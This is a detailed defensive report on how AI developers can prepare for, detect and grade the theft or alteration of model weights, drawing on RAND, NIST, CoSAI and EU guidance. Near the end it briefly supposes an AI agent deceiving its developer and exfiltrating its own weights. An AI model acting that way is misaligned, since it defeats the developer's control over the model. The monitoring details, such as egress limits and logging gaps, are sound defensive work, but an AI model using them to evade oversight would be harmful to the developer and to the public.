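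The bait at level 3, which RAND calls a honeypot, works like the honeytokens in CISA's playbook. The fake copy of the weights could sit on a server that no employee can legitimately access, and most employees shouldn't know where the honeypots are. RAND adds that honeypots are controversial and many experts consider them ineffective. A careful thief who already knows where the real weights are would have no reason to touch a fake.

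Detection keeps improving up to level 4, but response procedures hardly develop after level 2. The team gets larger and more experienced, and testers at level 4 try to exfiltrate the weights, which would show whether the alarms work. RAND acknowledged that planning to reduce harm after a theft is important but put it outside the scope of the study. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still have no plan for what to do after a model is stolen.

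A later report by RAND extends the approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind advances in AI. It defines five further levels for them and matches these to the same five classes of attacker. Insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, while weights can be kept in a few guarded places. Anyone investigating a theft of weights should check whether the intruder also read the code and documents, which could help them improve the stolen model or train a successor.

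### Deployment corrections

A different approach comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They consider what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. Their four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During execution, the developer chooses from five kinds of restriction:

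- Blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- Limiting how often people can use the model
- Removing features or filtering outputs
- Prohibiting certain uses
- Shutting the model down, which can include destroying it

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. Users build autonomous agents on the model, and journalists discover that some of them are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company already has a playbook for this. The manager of its security operations centre takes the matter to the chief information security officer, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It informs customers, government agencies and other AI companies. Several months later, after identifying those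 responsible and adding new safeguards, it lifts the limit.

The example is more concrete than most guidance on AI incidents, with a trigger, named roles and a choice of actions. But all the restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues say their work doesn't apply to models with public weights, for which the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". A later account of the framework in Tech Policy Press (2024) makes the same point and calls the security of weights critical to keeping these tools usable.

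The same limit applies to a stolen model. The thief isn't a customer, so the developer has no account to close. Shutting down its own service would hurt its customers and leave the stolen copy running. Destroying the model would be worse, since the thief might then have the only copy.

The restrictions can still hinder someone who is extracting or distilling the model through its answers. RAND estimated that even at a limit of 100 tokens per second, extracting all of a model's weights would probably take months. That gives the developer time to notice, but someone who needs only a rough substitute could stop much earlier.

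O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers be careful about partners who have access to the weights. If a partner's copy leaks, a contract that lets the developer order the partner to disconnect its systems could prevent further copying, but the developer would have to negotiate that right in advance.

### Should there be a standard playbook?

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective areas of AI security work. It argues that existing approaches to incident response don't suit advanced AI. Established practice covers data leaks and privacy breaches, but it mostly leaves out model theft, attacks on a model's integrity and misaligned behaviour, and there are no clear ways to detect, attribute or remedy these.

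The ranking comes from a small group of experts. The researchers interviewed senior people in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines an area's importance, the effort it would take and how much others are already doing. Response playbooks aren't among the ten areas that scored highest for importance alone, so their high rank seems to come largely from being fairly easy or neglected. The experts ranked playbooks for AI incidents in general, and might have scored one for weight theft differently.

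Some of the people behind the paper have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers and governments, and two of those are co-founders with equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether these interests had influenced the method or the conclusions. The disclosure singles out recommendations on red-teaming (hiring experts to attack a system to test it), auditing, public-private partnerships, security standards and the oversight of agents, but not response playbooks, so the conflict seems less serious here than for some of the other priorities.

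Subject experts wrote the chapters, drawing on their own knowledge and the workshop. The incident response chapter proposes exercises, new tools for detection and investigation, and standardised playbooks for different roles in the supply chain. A developer's playbook, for instance, would cover when to freeze training, revoke customers' access or return to an earlier version of the model. As in CoSAI's framework, these actions apply to a model the developer still controls. The suggested exercises do include model theft, and such an exercise could help show what a playbook for theft should contain.

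NIST left detailed procedures out of Revision 3 because they change and vary too much for a static document. This objection applies strongly to AI developers, whose hardware and software change quickly. One company may keep its weights in a rented cloud and another in its own data centres, and the command that cuts off storage in one would not work in the other.

The two positions are closer than they appear. *AI Security Priorities* calls for reviewing existing work before starting new initiatives, and for testing playbooks in empirical studies and exercises before wide adoption. Much of what it wants to standardise is also fairly stable, such as who must contact whom and who has the authority to isolate a system. CACAO also addresses part of NIST's objection, because a playbook's creator can issue new versions and revoke old ones, and a company can add its own procedures to a shared outline.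 But a public playbook for weight theft would also show thieves what to expect. CACAO files can carry markings that restrict who may read them, but these work only if readers respect them.

A Community Profile for AI developers, one of the narrower versions Revision 3 allows for, would be a reasonable compromise. It could set out the outcomes a developer should achieve after a theft and leave commands and contact lists to each company's playbook. NIST has shown it is willing to adapt its framework to AI with the draft Cyber AI Profile, though that draft is much broader than incident response.

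NIST may be moving in this direction. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 event that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. The future work it lists includes updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also plans to look at monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. This work covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction, so it could include stolen weights.

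The US government's minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls should arrive sooner. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that they are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards include incident response, auditors could ask to see a developer's playbook for a stolen model.

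## What must be ready before an incident?

After a theft, a developer cannot go back and record who read a checkpoint the month before. In the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories recognise that information about the lead-up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice it. Much of the response to a weight compromise therefore depends on earlier work, which SANS calls preparation and NIST puts under Govern, Identify and Protect.

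### What carries over from ordinary preparation

The table sorts the Categories under these three Functions in NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3. An item carries over if a competent security team could do it for a training environment much as it would for any other system. It needs adapting if the aim is the same but model weights require a different method. An item is new if it has no row in NIST's profile.

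| Part of Revision 3 | Sorting | What a training environment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: context and legal duties | Needs adapting | AI-specific reporting rules on the list of duties |
| Govern: risk strategy | Carries over | Security weighed alongside other business risks |
| Govern: roles and authorities | Needs adapting | Roles for research teams and the staff who run the clusters |
| Govern: policy | Carries over | An incident response policy |
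| Govern: oversight | Carries over | A strategy that takes past incidents into account |
| Govern: suppliers | Needs adapting | Terms for copies on hardware that others own |
| Identify: assets | Needs adapting | A register of every copy of the weights |
| Identify: risk assessment | Needs adapting | The developer's own AI agents among the possible threats |
| Identify: improvement | Carries over | Exercises, some of them with suppliers |
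| Protect: identities and access | Needs adapting | Personal accounts for researchers, separate ones for agents |
| Protect: training | Carries over | Staff who know their part in a response |
| Protect: data | Needs adapting | Few backups, encrypted with separate keys |
| Protect: platforms | Needs adapting | Logs that connect each read of a checkpoint to a job and a person |
| Protect: resilience | Carries over | Spare capacity and protected networks |
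| None | New | A limit on outbound data, based on the size of the model |
| None | New | Custody rules for forensic copies of weights |

More than half of the existing Categories need adapting, but usually only in part. Most of the AI-specific work is in the inventory, logs, backups and contracts.

NIST has begun to put logs ahead of backups for securing AI systems. Its draft Cyber AI Profile proposes priority 1, the highest of three levels, for logs and priority 2 for backups, whereas Revision 3 rates backups above logs.

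*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers some help with preparation. It contains draft controls for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to protect weights from the most capable governments. The controls come from ten families in NIST's control catalogue, but the draft leaves out the families for audit, contingency planning (which includes backups) and incident response. The omission is largely deliberate, because this first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features. NIST is also developing additions to the catalogue for AI systems and their components, including model weights. For now, developers have to work out many of the details themselves.

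### The register of weight copies

A register of weight copies lists every place where a developer stores a model's weights. The European Commission's code requires a basic version, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold unreleased model parameters. Nelson and colleagues recommend that data inventories also include owners and classifications, which help show what data an incident may have involved. Investigating a weight compromise requires more detail than either the registry or such an inventory provides.

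One important addition is a hash, a short value that software calculates from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. The sample entry below describes one copy of an imaginary model with 800 billion weights.

| Field | Sample entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Model R, step 480,000, before refusal training | Which version did the intruder reach? |
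| Location | Cluster storage, array 7, hall 2; copy 2 of 3 | What should the team isolate, and where else should it look? |
| Hash | A SHA-256 value for each file | Has anyone altered this copy? |
| Size | 1.6 terabytes; a usable copy might need only 160 gigabytes | Was the unexplained egress large enough to hold the model? |
| Format | 16 bits per weight, in 64 files of 25 gigabytes | Did the intruder read all the files or only some? |
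| Encryption state | Encrypted on disk with a 256-bit key, decrypted only in memory | Did the thief get weights or unreadable data? |
| Key holder | Key 0419, held by the security team's key service | Which records show whether anyone used the key? |
| Capability level | Highest internal tier | How dangerous would the loss be? |
| Permitted readers | Training job account, backup service, four named engineers | Was this read authorised? |

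Suppose an intruder used an engineer's account to copy files from array 7, and 200 gigabytes left the network the same night. RAND advises assuming that a tenth of the model's full size may be enough for a compressed copy, so the team can tell from the size field that the intruder could have taken the whole model. But the intruder could compress the weights that much only if they were readable. If the key service has no record of anyone using key 0419 that night, the intruder may have taken only encrypted data. Without the encryption and key fields, the team would have to assume that it had lost the model.

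The list of permitted readers matters because a read by an authorised account can still be suspicious. If an engineer whose account read the weights is on the list, the team has to ask whether the engineer was using the account at the time. If the engineer isn't on the list, someone has given the account too much access, and the team should check what else it can read.

When investigators find a suspected stolen copy, they can check its hashes against the register. An exact copy will match even if the thief has renamed it, and a hash for each file allows a match when only part of the model turns up. If the thief has compressed the weights or saved them in another format, every hash will be different, and investigators would have to compare the weights themselves or the two models' answers.

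A training run can save hundreds of checkpoints, so nobody will maintain the register reliably by hand. The software that saves a checkpoint should create its entry, and any tool that copies, moves or deletes a checkpoint should update the register. Regular searches of storage can find copies missing from the register. When someone deletes a checkpoint, the developer should record the time of deletion and keep the entry, because a thief may have copied the file beforehand.

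The register would help a thief, since it shows which copies are most valuable and where they are, so few people should be able to read all of it. The response team also needs a recent copy of the register on a separate system, because an intruder with administrator rights could alter the original or lock the team out.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

Besides the register of who was allowed to read a checkpoint, investigators need logs of who actually read it. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a few log servers. In a training environment, cluster administrators should not be able to edit the logs on those servers.

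There is little guidance on how long to keep logs. CoSAI advises companies to set retention objectives when they design a system but doesn't suggest any periods. The European Commission's code requires companies to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, but this requirement doesn't specify how long to keep ordinary logs recorded before anyone suspects an incident.

Two years would be a reasonable minimum retention period for these logs. That would cover a closed model's lead over open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at less than a year, and leave a year in case the compromise is discovered late. The periods below are based on this reasoning.

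| Record | What each entry should show | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of checkpoint storage | Account, job number, file, bytes read, time | Two years |
| Key use | Key, requester, approvers, purpose, refused requests | Two years, or as long as a copy under that key exists |
| Scheduler jobs | Who submitted the job, program hash, machines, network addresses, start and end | Two years |
| Egress volumes | Source, destination, bytes sent each minute | Two years; full copies of the traffic for 30 days |
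| Administrator sessions | Person, machine, commands, changes to permissions or logging | Two years; screen recordings for 90 days |
| Physical access | Entries and failed attempts, drives and other equipment moved in or out | Two years; video for 90 days |

The team should keep all the basic records for the same length of time because investigators have to combine them. A storage log might show that job 88213 read a checkpoint, but this is of little use if the scheduler has already deleted its record of the job. The records are small enough that cost is not a strong reason to delete them early. If a cluster produced ten million read records a day at 500 bytes each, two years of them would take about 3.7 terabytes, a little more than two copies of Model R. Full copies of network traffic are much larger, so the team deletes them sooner. The team should also have a tested way to stop all automatic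 deletion as soon as it suspects a compromise.

### Why ordinary logging falls short

Much of the work in a training environment runs in containers, which are packages of software that the scheduler starts on any free machine and removes when the job ends. A log stored only inside a container is deleted with it. Containers also reuse network addresses, so the address that sent data out at 3.00 may belong to a different researcher's job at 3.20. An investigator who looks up the address the next morning could accuse the wrong person.

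The operator needs to send logs out of the container while it runs and record which job had which address and when. The machines' clocks also have to agree. CoSAI recommends an identifier that links activity across sessions and services. The scheduler's job number could serve as that identifier for activity involving weights if the storage system and the key service also record it.

Shared research accounts make it hard to trace activity to one person. If twelve people use an account called "evaluation", investigators can't tell from even a perfect log which of them acted, or whether someone else used a stolen password. The European Commission's code calls for companies to restrict account sharing. Researchers can log in under their own names and receive a temporary credential for each job, while still sharing files and computing time with their team.

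AI agents need their own identities as well. An agent that works through a researcher's account may read hundreds of files while the researcher is asleep, and the log will record that activity under the researcher's name. NIST's draft profile advises organisations to treat AI systems separately from other users of a network and give them their own permissions. The log should also show which person started each agent.

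Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement that puts systems with direct access to the most capable models' weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed programs can run there, and nobody can write code interactively. This makes unusual activity easier to recognise, because investigators have a complete list of the programs that should be running. These restrictions would also slow research that needs the weights. Other experiments, including those that AI models write and run themselves, run outside the enclaves.

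The enclaves also have a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave. The draft lets each developer set the limit. For Model R, a limit of one megabit per second would allow 10.8 gigabytes a day, so sending 160 gigabytes would take about 15 days. The limit would also help investigators. If an intruder had access for three days, at most about 32 gigabytes could have left through that connection, even if the intruder had erased every log.

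That calculation covers only the network. Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, so the developer would need to record those drives just as carefully. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave.

### When a safety copy becomes a target

Each extra copy of a model's weights gives a thief another target, but general advice favours making extra copies, which is sensible for most data. NIST gives backups High priority. CoSAI tells developers to make secure backups of models and test them regularly, and lists "Model weight copies" among the evidence to preserve during containment. If a developer has one working copy and three backups, and two investigators each make a forensic copy, there are six copies to protect, two of them made while an intruder may still be in the network.

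The developer can reduce this conflict by considering what each copy is for. Reading a file doesn't change its contents, so the evidence of a theft is in the logs and on the machines the intruder used, not in the weights. A forensic copy of the weights is useful mainly if someone has altered them, because researchers may need to study the altered model for a hidden trigger.

Developers can often store a checkpoint's hashes instead of another full copy. If the developer recorded the hash of each file when it saved the checkpoint, investigators can later show whether the files have changed, using a few kilobytes of records instead of terabytes of weights. The hashes have to be on a system the intruder could not reach. The developer still needs some backups, because hashes can't restore a damaged model or show what an attacker did to it. It can limit these to a few milestones and the latest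 clean checkpoint and delete the rest, which also leaves attackers fewer copies to target.

The remaining backups should be encrypted. Each should have a different key from the working copy, and the keys should be kept in a separate system with different administrators, so that someone who breaks into the backup store gets only unreadable data. The drawback of encryption is that a developer who loses a backup's key also loses the backup. Thiergart and colleagues recommend requiring two people to approve operations on weights or their keys, which could be done by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

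Two-person approval can delay an emergency response. Under the NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adapt, organisations should consider this risk where public safety requires an immediate response. A developer could require two people to copy or decrypt weights but let one person block access to them, since blocking a legitimate job is usually much easier to undo than releasing a model.

Testing a backup creates another risk, because someone has to decrypt it to check that it works. The developer should run the test inside the protected environment, register the temporary copy, and delete it afterwards. Skipping the tests would be worse, because the developer might then discover that a backup is faulty only after an attacker had destroyed the original.

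If investigators do need a full copy of altered weights, they can encrypt it onto a drive that is not connected to any network, record the copy's hash, seal the drive in a tamper-evident bag and lock it in a safe that takes two people to open. A chain-of-custody record shows who has held the drive and when. Nelson and colleagues note that teams don't follow formal custody procedures for every incident, but a possible theft or sabotage of a valuable model could easily lead to a prosecution. The drive also needs a review date, so that someone destroys it once neither investigators nor lawyers need it.

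Forensic images of whole machines need similar care. If the storage system encrypts its disks and keeps the keys elsewhere, a disk image contains no readable weights, but a memory capture may, because a model has to be decrypted to run. The team should treat any memory capture from a training or inference machine as another copy of the weights and enter it in the register.

### Agreements with cloud and data centre operators

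When a developer rents its hardware, some of the evidence belongs to the provider. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define each side's responsibilities, including how information flows and when the provider may act for the customer. They suggest that customers consider letting providers contain some types of incident automatically. A provider might also spot an attack sooner than the developer because it can compare activity across many customers.

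For model weights, the contract should cover at least the following:

- A contact who can act at any hour, and a way to prove that a request is genuine
- Access to the provider's own records of storage reads, administrator sessions and entry to the building, with the same two-year retention
- A promise to set aside affected machines on request, before wiping them or renting them to someone else
- Prompt notice if an intruder breaks into the provider, even if the provider sees no sign that the weights were involved
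- A list of every place where the provider stores copies, including its own backups
- Limits on what the provider may tell other customers about the incident

The request to set machines aside is especially urgent because accelerators are expensive, so a provider has a strong incentive to give an idle one to another customer within minutes. The developer may have to agree to keep paying for the machines while investigators examine them.

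Providers are also a source of risk. Nelson and colleagues point out that providers' staff often have privileged access to customers' systems, and that a provider may have a malicious insider or an intruder in its own systems. The developer therefore needs a way to investigate without alerting the provider's ordinary support staff, such as a named contact in the provider's security team. Exercises that include the provider would show whether these arrangements work. The playbook should also state who may invoke each agreement.

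### Outside investigators and government contacts

Few developers will have enough forensic specialists for a long investigation. Arranging a contract with an outside firm in advance gives them time to agree on prices, response times and confidentiality. It also gives them time to complete the background checks in the European Commission's code, which apply to contractors too and would be hard to finish right after a theft.

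The firm's usual methods may also need to change. Investigators commonly take disk images back to their own laboratory, but a developer should insist that anything that may contain weights stays on its premises. Thiergart and colleagues propose that visitors without the highest level of vetting have a constant escort in the protected area. A developer with this rule would need enough escorts on call, or the investigators could have to wait to enter.

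Investigators may want to use AI to search the logs, so the team should choose a model in advance. It may need one it can run on its own machines, as Hugging Face did during an investigation. CoSAI warns that attackers may also target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments.

A developer should arrange its government contacts before an incident because reporting deadlines can be short. Under the European Commission's code, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, has five days to send the EU's AI Office an initial report. Finding the right office and a secure way to send the report could use up much of that time. The developer should have a named contact and a deputy at each agency it expects to deal with, and should designate the employees who may speak to them.

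Companies can't yet assume that a good channel exists for sharing information about threats and incidents with governments. *AI Security Priorities* ranks trusted systems for this as the second most important area of AI security work, and it also calls on governments to share classified intelligence with developers. A developer may need employees with security clearances to receive that intelligence, and clearances can take months to obtain.

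### Talking without the company network

An intruder in the company's network may be able to read its email and chat. If the response team discusses its plan there, the intruder could finish copying the weights or delete evidence before anyone acts. The team needs a separate messaging service with its own accounts, on devices that the company's administrators don't control. Logging in with the usual company password would be unsafe, because the intruder may have that too.

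Each responder should also have a printed list of phone numbers, including those of the cloud operator, the forensic firm and the government contacts. Software can now imitate a person's voice, so callers should confirm who they are with an agreed phrase or have the other person ring back on a listed number. The playbook, the contracts and the latest copy of the register should be available offline.

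Staff inside a secure building can be hard to contact. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the areas where people can access the weights. An engineer inside might not see an urgent message for hours, and couldn't take a phone call while working on the affected machine. The developer would need a wired messaging terminal on a separate network, or someone to carry messages in and out.

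## When should a suspicion be declared a weight compromise, and how severe is it?

Once the security team receives logs from the training environment, analysts must decide which anomalies in them count as an incident. This is the identification step of the SANS cycle. With model weights, analysts often make this decision before anyone knows whether a copy has left the network.

### Criteria for a declaration

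Under DE.AE-08 in NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, an organisation declares an incident when adverse events meet criteria it has already defined. In that publication, Nelson and colleagues recommend applying the criteria to both the known and the assumed characteristics of the activity, and considering known false positives. If analysts know that an intruder's account read a checkpoint but can't tell whether it kept a copy, they can assume that it did and declare an incident on that basis.

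Known sources of false positives in a training environment include nightly backups, evaluation jobs and research tools that load the whole model. A developer should define exceptions for these narrowly, by program hash, schedule and destination. If analysts ignore everything the backup account reads, an intruder who steals that account can read the weights without being investigated.

NIST leaves the criteria themselves to each organisation. For weight compromise, a developer could declare an incident as soon as any of these is true:

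- A person, program or AI agent has read, copied or changed weights without permission
- Someone without permission holds a password, key or other access that would let them do so
- An account has read a whole checkpoint, or data amounting to a tenth of its size has left the network, and nobody has explained it within an hour
- A checkpoint's hash no longer matches the register of weight copies
- Logging has stopped without explanation on a system that stores weights
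- An outsider has shown evidence of holding the weights that would be hard to fake

A theft could finish within the one-hour limit, but a much shorter limit would often run out before an analyst had found the person who started the job. A usable copy of Model R, the imaginary model in the sample register, might need only 160 gigabytes, which a thief could send in about 21 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer whose hardware restricts outbound data to one megabit per second could allow a day, because only a small part of the model could leave in that time.

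Declaring an incident starts the response but doesn't commit the developer to the view that a theft took place. The team can withdraw the declaration once an innocent explanation holds up. The developer should decide in advance who may declare an incident and who may withdraw the declaration.

### Why ordinary severity scales misjudge theft

After declaring an incident, the team must decide how urgently to treat it. Nelson and colleagues say that evaluating the risk and setting the priority are "perhaps the most critical decision points" in incident response, and they advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. The table applies the six factors they give as examples to a ransomware attack on a company's billing system and to the quiet copying of a model's weights.

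| Factor | Ransomware on the billing system | Copying of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Asset criticality | High | High, if the company has rated the checkpoint itself and not just the server |
| Functional impact | Severe, because the company can't collect payments | None, because the model still serves customers |
| Data impact | Customers' personal records at risk | No personal records, and the original file is intact |
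| Stage of observed activity | Late and obvious, because the attacker demands money | Often unclear |
| Threat actor | Usually a criminal group | Possibly a government or an employee |
| Recoverability | Good, if the backups work | None once a copy is outside |

A company that ranks incidents mainly by outages and lost personal records would put the ransomware at the top of its scale and the theft near the bottom. A recoverability rating can also mislead the team if it measures the effort needed to restore normal service, because a theft of weights breaks nothing and so scores low.

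NIST's 2012 advice not to prolong the response to an unrecoverable loss makes some sense after a thief has finished copying the weights, but while the copying continues, the fact that they can't be recovered is the best reason to hurry. How far the theft has progressed should therefore matter more than it would in most incidents. Nelson and colleagues recommend trying to find incidents early, noting that the signs of an attack may be more obvious later but its impact may also be much larger by then.

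In guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft argues that "severity resists simple quantification". For example, it treats a model giving inaccurate medical information as more serious than the same model getting a trivia question wrong. Microsoft also warns that some AI harms don't fit the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a triage team without suitable categories will file them under "other".

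Microsoft is mainly concerned with harmful outputs, and a theft of weights fits the confidentiality category well enough. But the argument about severity also applies to theft. The number of gigabytes stolen doesn't measure severity, because one checkpoint might be less capable than a free model while another of the same size could help someone make a biological weapon.

### A ladder of confidence

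A workable scale for weights needs to combine how sure the team is of a loss with how much harm the model could do. The version below is an illustration, not a published standard. It starts with four degrees of confidence:

- Access possible: someone could have read the weights without permission, but no record shows that they did
- Access shown: records show that someone did read them
- Transfer shown: enough data for a usable copy has left the protected network
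- Copy seen outside: investigators have matched material found elsewhere to the weights

The table combines these with the model's capability to give a severity level, with 1 the most severe.

| Confidence | No better than free open-weight models | Better than free models, with no known dangerous capability | Able to give serious help with, for example, biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access possible | 4 | 3 | 2 |
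| Access shown | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Transfer shown | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy seen outside | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At level 4, the on-call analyst investigates during the shift. At level 3, a small team works on the incident the same day, and at level 2 the full response team works day and night. At level 1, the company's leaders, lawyers and outside investigators also join from the first hour. Moving up this scale involves both what Nelson and colleagues call escalation, which generally means more resources or time, and what they call elevation, which usually means involving more senior managers.

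Confirmed theft of a weak model is still a level 2 incident because the thief got past defences that may also protect better models. In the right-hand column, the team declares level 1 as soon as it finds unauthorised access in its records. If it waited for proof of a transfer, it would begin its fullest response only after the loss.

The team should rate a model by what it can do with its safeguards removed, since a thief can remove them. If an intruder could reach several checkpoints, the team should base the level on the most capable one. When the records that would settle a question are missing, or the intruder could have edited them, the team should assume the next higher degree of confidence. The developer needs to review each model's column in the table every few months, because open-weight models keep improving.

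For altered weights, the team can use the same first two degrees of confidence, but with writing to the weights in place of reading them. The third degree would be an altered model in use, and the fourth would be evidence that the alteration had caused harm. In these cases, the developer's dependence on the model matters as much as the model's capability, because even a modest model could do damage if it controls important systems.

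Microsoft cautions that severity frameworks can guide judgement but not replace it, and this applies here too. The boundaries between the columns depend on capability tests, which could miss a dangerous ability, so an experienced analyst should be free to raise the severity level without justifying it from the table.

### Three sample alerts

Suppose that at 23.40 a researcher's account reads all 64 files of Model R onto a research machine. Model R belongs in the right-hand column, and the researcher is one of the four engineers allowed to read it, so this isn't yet an incident. Analysts have an hour to explain the read. A matching job in the scheduler would help, as would evidence that the same program has read the model this way before and that the files have stayed on the machine.

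The analysts can also phone the researcher, which would help to reveal a stolen account, but a dishonest researcher would invent a reason for the read. Analysts therefore need at least one record that the researcher could not have created, such as an evaluation schedule written by another team. If the hour passes without an explanation, they should declare an incident at "access possible", which is level 2 for this model. If the researcher says they were asleep, the incident becomes "access shown" and level 1. A login from an unfamiliar device, or an interruption in the logs just before the read, would also make the alert more serious.

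In the next example, a security firm finds a cluster administrator's password for sale, and the account can read the storage arrays. The danger is imminent, so the developer can declare an incident without evidence that anyone has used the password. Since the account can reach Model R, the starting severity level is 2.

The team can withdraw the declaration of a weight compromise if the login also requires a physical security key that the administrator still has, or if the account could reach only encrypted files and had no way to decrypt them. The stolen password is then still an ordinary security incident. Unfamiliar logins or newly created accounts would be reasons to keep the declaration, and reads of Model R in the storage logs would raise the level to 1. If the administrator's account could edit those logs, a lack of recorded reads is weak evidence that nobody read the model, so the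 team should go to level 1 anyway.

Investigators also need to check the other systems the account could reach. Nelson and colleagues warn that investigators who search only superficially can underestimate an incident and fail to notice that it is continuing on other targets. This is particularly likely with an administrator's account, because it may give access to backups that nobody associates with the model.

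The last example is an email from a stranger who claims to have Model R and wants money. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents, monitoring the reports carefully and taking them seriously. But such a claim is easy to make, so the team has to find out what the sender actually has.

Answers from the model are weak evidence that a sender has the weights if customers can use the model, since the sender could have copied them from the public service. They are stronger evidence if the model is unreleased. A correct file hash doesn't prove that the sender has the weights, because they may have stolen only the register of hashes. The best test is to ask for short runs of weights from positions that the developer chooses. Someone with only half the file would have about a one in a thousand chance of having the right numbers for ten randomly chosen positions.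 If the sender has compressed the weights, the numbers will be close to the originals but won't match exactly, so a researcher has to compare them.

If the sample matches, the team should immediately classify the incident as "copy seen outside" at level 1, even if the logs show no sign of theft, because the thief might have copied the weights from a partner's premises or before the oldest surviving log. The team should not tell the sender which parts matched, because an extortionist could use the confirmation to find a buyer. If the sample comes from a renamed open-weight model, or the sender refuses to provide any weights, the claim is much less likely to be true, but the team should still search the logs for unexplained reads and egress before closing the case.

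### The cost of declaring too early

Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, whereas delay can do a great deal, and that staff should not suffer for raising an alarm early. This is convincing if escalation means waking ten people, but less so if every declaration stops a training run.

Rough figures suggest that declaring a compromise is worthwhile at a much lower chance of theft than pausing a training run. Suppose a false declaration occupies ten people for 12 hours at $150 an hour each, or $18,000 in all. Take the possible loss as $78 million, RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4. Declaring is then worthwhile if the chance of a real theft that the team can still prevent is above about 1 in 4,300. Pausing a training run on 10,000 accelerators, at $2 an hour each, would cost $480,000 a day, so a one-day pause is worthwhile only if that chance is above about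 1 in 160.

Legitimate work can trigger so many alerts that any one of them is very unlikely to be a real theft. If researchers and their tools read a full checkpoint 1,000 times a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags 1 per cent of those reads, analysts will get 3,650 false alerts a year. If one real theft occurs every ten years, only about 1 in 36,500 alerts will be real. Declaring an incident for every alert would cost about $66 million a year, and analysts would soon develop alarm fatigue and start closing alerts without reading them.

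A half-hour check of each alert would cost about $270,000 a year. If the checks cleared 99 per cent of the false alerts without missing the real theft, about three alerts a month would remain, each with roughly a 1 in 370 chance of being real. That chance is high enough to justify declaring a compromise but too low to justify pausing the run. On these assumptions, the developer should declare early and wait for stronger evidence, such as an unauthorised read, before taking the most expensive steps.

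The figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the harm a stolen model could do to other people. Including that harm would justify acting on a much smaller chance of theft for the most dangerous models. The calculation also assumes that the checks rarely miss a real theft, which is hard to verify because thefts are rare. Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning monitoring tools until both false positives and false negatives are at acceptable levels. A developer can have its own staff stage thefts to see whether the checks miss them. It can also count the declarations it later withdraws, since a team that never withdraws one is probably declaring too late.

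### Reporting clocks

Legal reporting deadlines may also start at this stage, but the rules differ on when a weight compromise counts. The five-day deadline in the European Commission's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, can start when a suspected compromise is reasonably likely. The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or the model itself, so an intruder reading the weights could count even if no copy left storage. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a weight compromise counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition in its amended text, which takes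 effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's deadline is 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Illinois has also adopted deadlines of 72 and 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

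On the ladder above, the European deadline could start at "access shown", or earlier if a theft seemed reasonably likely. In California and New York, even a confirmed copy outside the company would usually not start the deadline unless someone had been hurt. An exception might be an AI agent that deceived its developer to send out weights, because both states' laws separately cover models that subvert their developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that used either state's law to decide when to declare a compromise would miss most thefts.

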